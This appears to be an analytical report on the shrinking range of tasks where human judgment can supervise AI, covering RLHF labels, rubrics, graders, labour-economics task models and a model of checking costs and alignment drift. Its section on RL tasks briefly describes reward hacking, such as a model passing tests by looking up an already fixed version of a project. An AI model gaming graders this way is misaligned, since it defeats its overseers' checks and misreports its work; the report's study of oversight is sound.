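# The shrinking supply of tasks where human judgment can still supervise AI

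## Human judgments as training data, and tasks as units of work

Companies that build large AI models train and test them partly on human judgments of the models' work. A person might read two answers and mark the better one, write an example of a good answer, or list the points that a correct report must contain. A label is a recorded judgment of a piece of work, whether a score, a preference, a correction or a verdict. Supervision data is everything people produce for training or testing a model: labels, example answers, scoring criteria, and tasks with graders.

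Progress in AI reduces the number of tasks where human judgment can supervise AI in two ways. Machines replace people on the easy judgments because they cost less, and some of the models' work becomes too hard, too long or too plentiful for people to judge. Economists have long studied how workers and machines divide tasks, and AI researchers have measured how well people and models judge, but no established literature combines the two. Some of the steps that connect them in this report are therefore simple derivations rather than published results.

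### How a label changes a model

Before anyone supervises it, a language model is a program that continues text. OpenAI used human judgment to turn one such program, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers. The researchers used these and some 13,000 prompts to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that similar answers became more probable.

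The contractors then ranked answers that the model had written, and it is here that one can follow a single label. Suppose a contractor sees a request to summarise an article for a child, with four candidate answers, and puts them in order from best to worst. Four ranked answers make six pairs, each with a winner and a loser; nine answers, the most that anyone had to rank at once, make 36. The pairs train a reward model, which is a second language model altered so that it puts out a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. For each pair the training procedure computes

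loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where r is the score and σ is a function that converts a difference between scores into a probability. If the reward model scores both answers alike, it gives the contractor's choice a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer leads by two points, the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Training changes the reward model's weights to reduce the loss, so a pair that it had in the wrong order moves the weights a good deal and a pair that it already had right hardly moves them.

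The contractor's part ends there. The assistant model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, because a model trained hard enough to raise its score finds answers that score well without being good. A preference that took one person a few minutes to give thus slightly changes the scores of a great many answers that nobody read. *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) calls generative models "label amplifiers" when they extend a small core of human-made labels over a much larger body of data, a term that also fits the reward model.

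The effect was large enough that contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the labels were noisy. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. The reward models did about as well as that level of agreement allows. In a test that split the contractors into groups, the models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were in the training data 72% of the time, and the choices of contractors whose labels were not in the training data 70% of the time. A single label is weak evidence, so buyers often pool several before they rely on a verdict.

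### Criteria, tasks with graders, and test sets

A preference records that one answer is better, but not why. Developers have moved towards writing the reasons down in advance, as rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. A rubric, a term from school marking, is an explicit set of criteria that breaks a judgment of quality into parts that different judges can check separately. In the most detailed rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer gives the correct dose. Experts write some rubrics, language models write others, and sometimes a model writes a draft that a person corrects.

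Simple arithmetic turns the yeses and noes into a reward. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria weighted 5 and 2 but misses one weighted 3 scores 0.7. The method then combines this score with one for the final answer. If the two counted equally, a correct final answer would raise the total to 0.85. Some criteria name a specific error to avoid, and making that error cancels the credit. A problem with one checkable right answer amounts to a rubric with a single criterion, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out.

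Here, the human contribution has shifted from ranking answers to writing criteria. A contractor who ranks answers has to make a judgment for each prompt, and again for next month's model, while an expert writes the criteria once and a machine applies them to every later attempt.

A reinforcement learning (RL) task consists of a prompt, a setting in which the model can act, and a grader that scores the attempt. The setting might be a copy of a software project with a bug in it, and the grader a set of tests that should pass once the bug is fixed. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, explain that the model learns from differences between attempts. If it tries the same task 64 times and fails every time, or succeeds every time, it learns nothing under the common training methods. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2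 or 3%. They also worried about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work, for example by looking up a later version of the project in which a programmer had already fixed the bug. Building a grader that resists this takes many rounds of human checking. People therefore don't label the individual attempts, but they put a good deal of judgment into the task before the first attempt. Firms that used to sell mainly labels, such as Surge and Mercor, now sell these tasks as well.

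Developers also use human judgment to evaluate finished models. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* describes the traditional test set as a collection of verdicts that experts recorded in advance, such as whether a transaction is fraudulent. This works where there is one right answer. For open-ended work, somebody has to judge each new output, which can take considerable time. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. A comparison took more than an hour. With three samples from a model on each task and three graders for each sample, evaluating a single model requires 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a working year for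 one person.

### Dividing tasks between people and machines

The question of whether a person or a machine should make a judgment has the same form as an older question in labour economics. Task-based models address that older question by splitting work into many tasks and assigning each to people or machines by comparing costs. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) trace the foundations of these models to a 1998 paper by the economist Joseph Zeira. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) turned them into a tool for studying inequality.

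To study what computers do at work, Autor and colleagues called a task routine if a machine could carry it out by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down. In their model, computers and people are interchangeable in routine tasks, so the pay for routine work falls with the price of computing. Nonroutine work gains because cheaper routine inputs make it more productive. For example, a lawyer with a searchable archive writes a better brief. American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this account. From the 1970s on, routine work shrank and nonroutine analytical work grew, most of all in the industries that computerised fastest.

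The philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked that "we can know more than we can tell", which was a barrier to automation because people could not write down rules for work they could not explain. Labels avoid this problem. If enough people mark summaries as good or bad, a model can learn the pattern without anyone writing down the rules for a good summary. Judging was a standard example of work that stayed with people because they could not explain how they did it, and supervision data allows models to learn it.

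Later versions replace the two kinds of task with a continuum. With one type of worker and one type of machine, the central rule in Acemoglu and colleagues' account reduces to

cost of task x = the smaller of w / a(x) and R / b(x)

where w is the hourly wage, a(x) is how much of task x a worker completes in an hour, R is the hourly cost of the machine, and b(x) is how much the machine completes. The cheaper producer gets the task. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and gets through three documents costs $20 a document, and a machine that does the job equally well for $2 takes all of it. A machine that cannot do the task has a b(x) of zero, and no wage is high enough to change the assignment. The rule treats people and machines as complete substitutes within a task: one or the other does the whole of it. That is a simplification, and it matters later, when a person and a machine judge a piece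 of work together.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, arrange tasks along a line from N − 1 to N, in order of how much better people are at them than machines. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, the share of tasks people do is N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.6, people do 40% of the tasks. If automation raises I to 0.7, their share falls to 30%. If new tasks then appear at the top and raise N to 1.1, their share returns to 40%, but the work has changed because the line now runs from 0.1 to 1.1 and the oldest tasks have dropped off the bottom.

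This replenishment of tasks is the model's main contribution to the question of supervision. Computers removed clerical tasks and created programming, database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. However, new tasks do not necessarily arrive as fast as automation removes old ones. They also estimate that over the last three decades of their data, automation displaced workers faster than in the decades before, and new tasks arrived more slowly. In labelling, writing criteria and building graders are new tasks of this kind, and they appeared as machines were taking over the simple comparisons.

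### Judging as a task, and its two limits

Judging a piece of work is itself a task that takes effort, whether a person or a machine does it, so judging tasks can be ordered by difficulty. Two points in that order matter. Published models do not present them this way; this report does so for clarity.

The lower limit is the difficulty below which a machine's label is as good as a person's and cheaper, so buyers have no reason to pay for human labels. This limit corresponds to the point I in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

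The upper limit has no counterpart in that model, in which people can do every task above I. It is the difficulty above which unaided experts cannot give a reliable verdict within the checking budget, the most that a buyer will pay to have one piece of work checked. A reliable verdict is a judgment, often pooled from several labels, whose chance of error is below a stated level. Models still produce work above the upper limit.

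The human-label range lies between the limits, where unaided human judgment is both needed and good enough. If the lower limit rises faster than the upper one, the range narrows, and if the two meet, it is empty.

The upper limit depends on money as well as ability, so it also depends on how much output there is to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, argues that even if people could judge whether any given action by an AI system is acceptable, judging every action would cost too much. If a developer's budget is fixed and the output to check grows a thousandfold, the budget for each item falls to a thousandth of what it was. The document also predicts that AI judges will take over much of the work because they are cheaper, although they are less accurate. In practice, then, buyers may stop buying human labels somewhat before AI labels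 are fully as good.

Judging a **short summary** is now mostly below the lower limit, since the judge only has to compare a paragraph with a page. Even in 2023, according to a study that Huyen cites, the language model GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chat answers was better 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Some specialist judgments are now below the limit too. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared an open model with physicians on 29,511 judgments of whether a chatbot's medical answer met a stated criterion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's agreement with the physicians' labels was 0.698, and a physician's agreement with the other physicians' labels was 0.672. Both comparisons relied on human labels, and they measure agreement with people, not whether the judgments are correct. Summaries of longer texts take more work to judge, and Huyen notes that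 checking the summary of a book may require reading the book first.

**Contract review** is harder to place because it covers work of very different difficulty. In 2018 the legal software firm LawGeex had lawyers look for problems in five confidentiality agreements. ABA Journal's *AI software is more accurate, faster than attorneys when assessing NDAs* reports that the lawyers took 92 minutes on average and reached 85% accuracy, while the firm's software took 26 seconds and reached 94%. The vendor ran the test itself, on highly standardised documents, but the result is fair evidence that checking for known clauses has long been close to the lower limit. Judging a full review of an unusual contract, including advice on what to concede, is more like the professional work in GDPval. Expert graders there agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66% of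 the time. The automatic grader was a little worse, and a human verdict took an hour and was usable once pooled, so the work lay inside the human-label range. Those figures are from autumn 2025, and the five-point gap may not have lasted.

A **research-level proof** is usually above the upper limit. Huyen observes that most people can spot a wrong answer in first-grade arithmetic, but few can do so in doctoral mathematics. The few specialists who can follow a given proof may need weeks to check it, and no buyer would pay for that much work on one training example among thousands. An equally difficult proof of a famous conjecture could fall within the limit, because the budget for checking it is much larger. The single line also fails to account for machine checking. If the author writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can verify every step at little cost, and people need only confirm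 that the formal statement matches what they meant. A task can therefore be too hard for unaided experts to judge and still be graded cheaply and reliably.

Where no such grader exists, the alternative is to help the human judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting good behaviour from a system when fully checking its work takes too much time or money to do often. For example, a cleaning robot cannot ask about every object whether somebody still wants it. The term now also covers methods that help people supervise work they could not judge well unaided, usually with the help of AI. This shift follows the definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022), which concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant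 skills. The upper limit depends on both the resources needed to judge the work and people's ability to judge it.

### Three claims about a shrinking supply

The claim that human supervision is running short can mean that fewer kinds of work need human labels, that buyers purchase fewer labels, or that fewer people can provide them. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

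The range of work is the distance between the two limits. It can narrow while sales of labels rise, because sales also depend on how many models developers train, how much output they check, and how many labels they use for each verdict. For example, a company that stops buying judgments of summaries and starts ordering three expert opinions on every legal memorandum uses human labels for fewer kinds of work but might spend more on them.

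Purchases of human labels can also fall while the range of tasks people can judge stays the same. Once experts have written the criteria for a type of report, a machine can apply them to a million drafts, and the buyer needs only enough new human labels to check that the machine is applying them properly. Human judgment is as necessary as before, but a count of labels would show a decline and leave out the criteria and graders that replaced them.

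The number of capable judges depends on where the range lies as well as how wide it is. Ouyang and colleagues could recruit judges through a general freelance marketplace and a labelling company, using a screening test to select suitable applicants. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation, and their recruits averaged 14. If both limits of the range rise by the same amount, as many kinds of work need human labels as before, but the people who could once supply them no longer qualify. Training can enlarge the pool again, though slowly. Buyers may want more labels than they can get, so a shortage of judges does not imply lower demand.

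## A model of two costs: doing a task and checking it

Task-based models compare what it costs a person and a machine to do a task. "Some Simple Economics of AGI", a February 2026 working paper by the business-school researchers Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, adds a second comparison, between what it costs a person to check the machine's work and what the buyer will pay for the check. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. It models a whole economy rather than the market for labels, but it provides an equation for the upper limit.

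*In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release from MIT Sloan, Catalini's business school, describes the time a person needs to check complex work as "fixed by biology". In the equations, however, the cost of a check depends on several things that people can change.

### The two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu place all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, with the hardest to automate at the top. The cost of having AI do task i is

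c_A(i) = i / K_C

where K_C is the capacity of the machines: computing power multiplied by the knowledge that AI can draw on. If capacity doubles, the cost of every task halves. Machines take over a task once c_A falls below the wage, w.

The cost of having a person check task i is

c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here w is the checker's wage. The feedback delay, t_fb(i), is how long it takes to find out whether a piece of work is good. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment can take years to prove good or bad. S_nm is the stock of human expertise, and "nm" stands for "non-measurable" because nobody has yet turned this experience into data. The model multiplies the wage by the delay because the checker is responsible for the verdict until the outcome is known, so even a short review can be expensive. Expertise lowers the cost because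 an experienced person can often foresee the outcome.

A buyer pays for a check only if it costs less than the checking budget, B, so the upper limit is the point at which the cost of the check, c_H, reaches B. The core model has no equation for the lower limit. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can do, such as an automatic software test, as ordinary machine work, so a judgment no longer counts as checking once a machine can make it.

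The two comparisons divide tasks into four regions:

| | People can check it within the budget | A check costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does it for less than the wage** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **AI costs more than the wage** | Artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Fixing a software bug belongs in the safe industrial zone if good tests exist. A plumbing repair is artisan work because robots cannot yet do it cheaply and a leak soon reveals a bad repair. Corporate strategy worries the authors most. AI can write a persuasive plan for very little money, but nobody may know for years whether the plan was good, so firms have a reason to use it without checking it properly.

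Machines do a share m_A of tasks for less than the wage, people can afford to check a share m_H, and a share s_v meets both conditions. The measurability gap, m_A − m_H, is the paper's main gauge of danger.

### A worked example

The paper does not fit the model to data, so the numbers here are invented to show how it works. Let the wage be 1, expertise 10, the checking budget 0.5 and the feedback delay 10i, so that mistakes take longer to show up in tasks higher on the line. Checking task i then costs 1 × 10i / 10, which is i. People can afford to check every task below 0.5, or half of all tasks. Machines do every task below K_C, because i / K_C is then less than the wage.

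| Machine capacity (K_C) | Expertise (S_nm) | Tasks automated (m_A) | Automated tasks people can check | Proportion of automated tasks they can check | Gap (m_A − m_H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.7 |

While expertise stays at 10, more computing power reduces the proportion of automated work that people can check, but never the amount. It adds tasks to the automated set without removing any and doesn't change the cost of checking, so every automated task that people could check before remains checkable. The amount can fall only if checking becomes more expensive or budgets shrink. That happens if people lose expertise, as in the last row, if experts' pay rises, or if feedback becomes slower.

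A developer buying human verdicts on a fixed list of task types can get as many in the third row as in the first. But if the developer wants verdicts on a representative sample of everything a model does, people can supply all of them in the first row and only half in the third.

Even the falling proportion depends on the order of the tasks. In the example, tasks that are harder to automate also take longer to check. Murray offers some support for this in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reporting that companies have mostly adopted AI where they can check the results quickly, as with summaries, images and code. But if the delay is 10(1 − i), machines first take over the work whose mistakes take longest to appear, which might include investment advice. People can still check half of all tasks, but now it is the half that is hardest to automate. The proportion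 of automated work they can check then rises with computing power, from none at a capacity of 0.4 to 37.5% at 0.8 and half at 1.

The gap in the reversed case is again −0.1, then 0.3, then 0.5. At a capacity of 0.4 it is negative, which should mean safety, even though people can check none of the machines' work. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the risk comes from automated work that people cannot check, which is m_A − s_v. They still use the gap in their later equations, which is reliable only if the tasks line up roughly as in the table.

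The symbol s_v also needs care, because the paper uses it for both the amount and the proportion. By definition it is a share of all tasks, which rises from 0.4 to 0.5 in the first three rows. In the formula for the harm done by unchecked work it is a share of automated tasks, which falls from 100% to 50%. The formula is

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v) L_a

where L_a is the amount of work that AI agents do and τ, called alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far that work serves what people intended. With the first meaning of s_v, 60% of AI work in the top row would count as unchecked, when people can in fact check all of it. The authors do say which meaning they intend in this formula, and the two agree once machines do everything.

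Catalini and colleagues later use the verifiable share in a third sense, when they write that the growth of AI labour will eventually force it to zero. The share of task types cannot fall to zero in their model because it settles at m_H, but the share of individual pieces of work can. Experts who can check 1,000 contracts a year cover all of them when AI writes 1,000, and 1% when it writes 100,000. The core equations do not count pieces of work, so they are better at describing work that is too slow or expensive to judge than work that is too plentiful.

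### Expertise and alignment over time

The first of the paper's four propositions is the asymmetry in the worked example: computing power can push the automated share to 100%, but the share that people can check depends on expertise, wages, delays and budgets. The second concerns how expertise changes. People build it by doing work and by practising, and it fades at a steady rate, so in the long run it settles at

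S_nm* = (T_m + T_sim) / d

T_m is the share of time people spend on measurable work, the kind that machines can learn. T_sim is the share they spend on deliberate practice, for instance in simulations, and d is the rate at which expertise fades. If the shares are 0.4 and 0.1 and expertise fades by 5% a year, expertise settles at 10. If machines then take over half the measurable work, T_m drops to 0.2 and expertise settles at 6, as in the last row of the table. The paper calls this the missing junior loop, because beginners no longer get the routine work they used to learn from. Evidence is needed to tell whether this is happening, because in the model it follows from the assumption that people learn from measurable work and practice but not from checking. That assumption is questionable, since someone who reviews contracts all day presumably learns something about contracts.

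The third proposition gives the level at which alignment settles:

τ* = T_nm / (T_nm + η · gap)

T_nm is the share of time that people spend steering and checking AI. The gap is how far AI's abilities run ahead of people's checks, and a negative gap counts as zero. η (eta) measures how strongly this gap makes AI drift from people's intentions. With T_nm at 0.3 and η at 1, alignment settles at 0.5 when the gap is 0.3, and at 0.3 when the gap is 0.7. If people spend no time steering or checking AI while a gap remains, alignment decays towards zero.

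This is the least convincing of the four. If the gap is zero, the formula gives perfect alignment for any amount of checking above zero, even a minute a year. It also assumes that drift happens whenever people cannot check. But a finished AI model does not change because its users stop checking its work. Drift would have to come from further training on poorly judged work, or from using the model for new purposes, and the formula includes neither.

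The fourth proposition is that larger budgets, more practice and faster feedback all increase the share of work that people can check. Once expertise has fallen to 6, any of three changes could return that share from 0.3 to 0.5. Buyers could raise the checking budget from 0.5 to 0.83, better records and monitoring could shorten every feedback delay by 40%, or people could raise their practice time from 0.1 to 0.3, which would eventually restore expertise to 10.

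Higher pay for experts could work against the last of these. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let an expert's wage rise faster with experience than the expert's speed does. Someone with four times the experience might check work in a quarter of the time but earn eight times as much, so each check would cost twice as much. Applied to the whole economy, the same formula would make checks cheaper when expertise is lost, the opposite of the second proposition. The formula makes more sense as a comparison between individual experts at one time, with scarcity as a separate reason for wages to rise.

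The paper adds to its core model an effect it calls the codifier's curse. When experts check AI output, they produce scores, corrections and marked-up documents that developers can use to train the next model. If these labels increase the knowledge in K_C by a tenth, capacity rises from 0.4 to 0.44 and machines take over another 4% of tasks. An expert who refuses to sell such labels gains little, because another expert with similar experience will probably sell them instead.

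In this account, labels make it cheaper for machines to do work. As the reward model in InstructGPT showed, labels also train machines to judge work, an effect the paper's equations leave out. This training raises the lower limit, so buying human labels can reduce later demand for similar labels even if the machines get no better at the work itself.

All four propositions follow in a few lines from the definitions, and none is an estimate. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the paper sympathetically in the newsletter *Import AI 447* but felt that its theory sections were there more for show than to support the argument. That criticism is fair to the alignment equation, for which the paper offers no measured values, but too harsh on the cost equations, which show that the amount and the proportion of checkable work can move in opposite directions.

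### How fast machine costs fall

Epoch AI has estimated how quickly the cost of doing a task is falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI, at different dates. The cost fell about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the cost of computing. The longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), estimates that the cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) highlights one example from that report. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04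 cents.

The rate varies a good deal around the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another, and a range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold for the price of a given level of performance.

In the worked example, capacity has to grow 2.5-fold, from 0.4 to 1, which takes a little over four months at 13-fold a year. If the loss of routine work began on the first day, expertise would fall from 10 to 9.93 over those months, and would still be 8.4 after ten years. So on these numbers, the proportion of work that people can check halves long before lost expertise much reduces the amount they can check. The rate at which expertise fades is invented, but the true rate would have to be far higher for lost expertise to matter first.

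The comparison is still too simple because the equation for c_A gives every task a price from the start, while there are tasks that no model can yet do at any price. Epoch's figures show how quickly a level of performance becomes cheap after some model has reached it, but not how soon AI will manage those tasks. Epoch also measured price falls on benchmarks made up of questions and games that a computer can score, so its figures are for work that is easy to check.

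For the lower limit, this implies that human labels will seldom stay cheaper than machine judgments for long. A machine judgment that costs $2 this year would cost about 15 cents next year at the average rate of decline, while a person's would cost about the same. If buyers keep paying people, the more likely reason is that the machine's judgment is not good enough.

### Mistakes by the checker and by the machine

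Feedback delay is a good measure of how difficult investments are to check, but a poor one for many other kinds of work. There may be no later event that settles whether a research-level proof is correct, and the difficulty comes from the hours a specialist must spend checking it. Catalini and colleagues mention mathematical proofs as an example of easy verification, where checking takes much less effort than full understanding, but this is true of formal proofs and not of ordinary research-level ones.

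The cost equation also has no term for how often a check gives the wrong answer. If buyers in the worked example have to pool three opinions to get a reliable verdict, a verdict on task i costs 3i, and people can check only the tasks below 0.17. The share of tasks they can check drops from a half to a sixth, even though wages, delays and expertise haven't changed.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats thoroughness in more detail. It formally models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. The cost of checking rises more and more steeply with care, because a quick look finds the obvious errors, while finding deeper ones requires redoing a calculation or consulting a specialist. When the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. Before AI, only a worker's speed mattered in this model. With AI, two equally fast workers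 can produce results of different quality because one is better at finding errors.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, the AI gets it right 80% of the time, and a check finds half of the errors. The worker then redoes one task in ten, which adds an average of six minutes per task to the time spent checking, and one result in ten is still delivered with an error. If the AI improves to 95%, the same check leaves only 2.5% of results wrong. A buyer who can accept 5% wrong needs a check that finds three-quarters of the errors when the AI is 80% accurate, and no check when it is 95% accurate.

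Better AI can therefore reduce the need for checks, an effect that Catalini and colleagues do not include in c_H. But people must first establish that the AI is right 95% of the time, which requires reliably judging a sample of its work. If they cannot judge the work, they cannot know whether it is safe to stop checking it.

Checking a sample takes far fewer judgments than checking every item, though. To cover 100,000 contracts, a buyer might need good judgments on a few hundred. Sampling therefore helps when there is too much work to check, but not when the work is too difficult to judge.

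*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows another way in which better AI saves checking time. In its model, a job consists of steps. The worker can have AI do one step at a time, checking each result and repeating the request until it succeeds, or hand over several steps in a row and check only the last. If a check takes five minutes and the AI succeeds 90% of the time, doing three steps separately takes 3 × 5 / 0.9, or about 17 minutes of checking. A chain succeeds only if all three steps go right in the same attempt. If the steps succeed independently, that happens 73% of the time, so the expected checking time is 5 / 0.73, or about 7 minutes. If the AI succeeds only half the time on each step, the chain takes 40 minutes of checking and the separate steps take 30. With three equal steps, chaining takes less checking time once the success rate passes about 58%.

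As AI improves, workers have a reason to judge fewer intermediate steps, even though they still can. The labels they would have produced are then missing, and a developer who wants to train a model on good and bad steps has to pay for them separately. The calculation also relies on the final check to reveal any earlier failure. But a contract can read well and still rest on an early misreading of the client's instructions.

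### Budgets, new tasks and machine checkers

In the core model the checking budget stays the same however cheap AI becomes, but the buyer could spend some of the savings from cheaper AI on checks. Suppose the budget for checking a task is whatever AI saves compared with a person's wage. In the worked example, the budget for task i is then 1 − i / K_C. People can check the tasks below 0.29 at a computing capacity of 0.4, those below 0.5 at a capacity of 1, and those below 0.91 at a capacity of 10. The amount of work that people can check therefore grows with capacity. The share of automated work that they can check falls from 71% to 50% as capacity goes from 0.4 to 1, then rises to 91% as capacity goes from 1 to 10.

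This case favours human checking because it assumes that wages stay the same as demand for checkers grows, and that buyers spend the savings rather than keep them. Catalini and colleagues argue that many buyers would keep the savings and leave the risk to others. The calculation still shows that the result depends heavily on whether the budget is fixed. Where a buyer wants a check and can pay for it, cheaper AI may raise the upper limit.

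The model also keeps the line of tasks fixed from 0 to 1, without the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo add at the top. If the worked example gained a fifth more tasks and people could check none of the new ones, the checkable share of all tasks would fall from 50% to 42%. If people could check all of the new ones, it would rise to 58%. Both are plausible, since the new tasks include long, difficult work by AI as well as writing criteria.

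The model also allows machines to check machines. The buyer chooses the cheaper of a human check, which costs w · t_fb(i) / S_nm, and a machine check, which costs ξ / K_C. Here ξ (xi) is the amount of computing a check requires, which is the same for every task. Suppose ξ is 0.2. At a capacity of 0.4, a machine check costs 0.5, which is no less than the budget. At a capacity of 0.8, it costs 0.25, and the buyer uses machines to check every task above 0.25. On paper, the share of tasks that somebody can afford to check rises from 50% to 100%.

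Under the formula, machines take over the most expensive human checks first, and people keep the easy ones. So far, buyers of labels have instead given the easy judgments to machines and paid experts for the hard ones. The formula differs from practice because it compares prices without accounting for the quality of the machine's judgment.

Catalini and colleagues deal with quality separately, through a penalty. If the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it have learned from similar data, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so the model multiplies η, the strength of the drift, by a number "much greater than one" when machines do the checking. The paper does not measure this number, but with a penalty of 5, a gap of 0.3 and the earlier values, alignment would settle at 0.17 instead of 0.5. The penalty has to apply to the gap that human checks leave open. If machine checks count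 towards closing the gap, the penalty multiplies zero and has no effect.

Shared mistakes weaken a machine check, but they don't make it worse than no check. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its work wrong. If a second AI misses a fifth of those errors, 2% of the work is wrong after the check. If the second AI has the same blind spots as the first, it might miss four-fifths of the errors, leaving 8% wrong. The danger is that the buyer believes the figure is 2% and relies on the system for work where 8% is unacceptable. According to Murray, Catalini described the result of AI checking AI as a false sense of confidence. The size of the problem depends on how often the two systems fail on the same tasks, which researchers can measure.

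### Whether better AI makes human judgment more valuable

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reach a more hopeful view of human judgment. They compare AI to a bicycle for the mind. It replaces the effort and skill of carrying out an idea, but people still have to notice where something could be improved (opportunity judgment) and decide which action is best in which circumstances (payoff judgment). Full automation has a lasting handicap because a machine has to apply judgments that somebody specified in advance, while a person can adapt on the spot. As the tools improve, flexible judgment therefore becomes more valuable, and firms become less likely to automate entire jobs.

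Catalini, Hui and Wu give two replies. First, they argue that the handicap will not last, because once somebody records how experts handle unusual cases, machines can learn from the records and fewer tasks will need a person. Second, a manager who can recognise good work from one AI agent may be unable to keep up with a hundred agents at once, however sound the manager's judgment is.

The first reply is the stronger one where experts' decisions leave a clear record and results come quickly, as in software. It is weaker where each case is different or where nobody finds out whether the decision was right, because a machine then has little to learn from. The second reply does not contradict Agrawal and colleagues, because one good judge's time becomes more valuable if a hundred agents compete for it.

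The production function in the Catalini model leads to the same conclusion. It combines measurable work, done by people or by AI under human checks, with the human capacity to steer and verify, and each makes the other more productive. If the two have equal weight, four times as much measurable work doubles the value of another unit of human judgment. Both sides can therefore expect an hour of expert judgment to become more valuable, but they disagree about how many tasks will still need it. A buyer of labels could face rising prices for expert verdicts even as fewer tasks require them.

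Restrepo (2025), who helped to develop the models in which new tasks replenish human work, goes further than either in a chapter on the long-run economics of AGI. The chapter assumes that computing power can perform all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, machines take over every task that growth depends on, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Catalini and colleagues object that this leaves out the cost of human checks. But checking is valuable work too, so on Restrepo's assumption computing power can do it, and the cost of human checks would not hold back automation for long. The objection holds only for tasks where machine judges remain less reliable than people.

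## Where machine labels replace human labels

Because machine judgments are getting cheaper so quickly, where they replace human labels depends mainly on whether they are good enough to use. Developers can replace human labels with an AI judge's verdicts or with a program that tests the result. They can also have a model write the tasks and graders that people used to write. All three still need some human work, but much less per label.

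### AI judges

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), which surveys the use of models as evaluators, writes the basic operation as

ŷ = J(x, C)

An AI judge takes a piece of work and its context, such as the original request and a rubric, and returns a verdict. The verdict can be a score, a preference between two answers, or a yes or no on each criterion. Once these verdicts matched people's often enough on open-ended tasks, developers began using them to compare models, supply rewards in reinforcement learning, and filter machine-written training data.

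In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared AI feedback with human feedback by training models on equal numbers of labels from each, so the comparison did not account for the lower price of AI labels. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or about 4 cents each.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data that cost the same amount. They trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, to give helpful answers and to summarise text. For the synthetic data, a small language model generated user requests and two answers to each. A larger model judged each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. The human data came from existing collections of preferences. The researchers first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained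 it on the pairs. Another AI judge compared each model's answers with reference answers, and the model's win rate was the share of comparisons it won.

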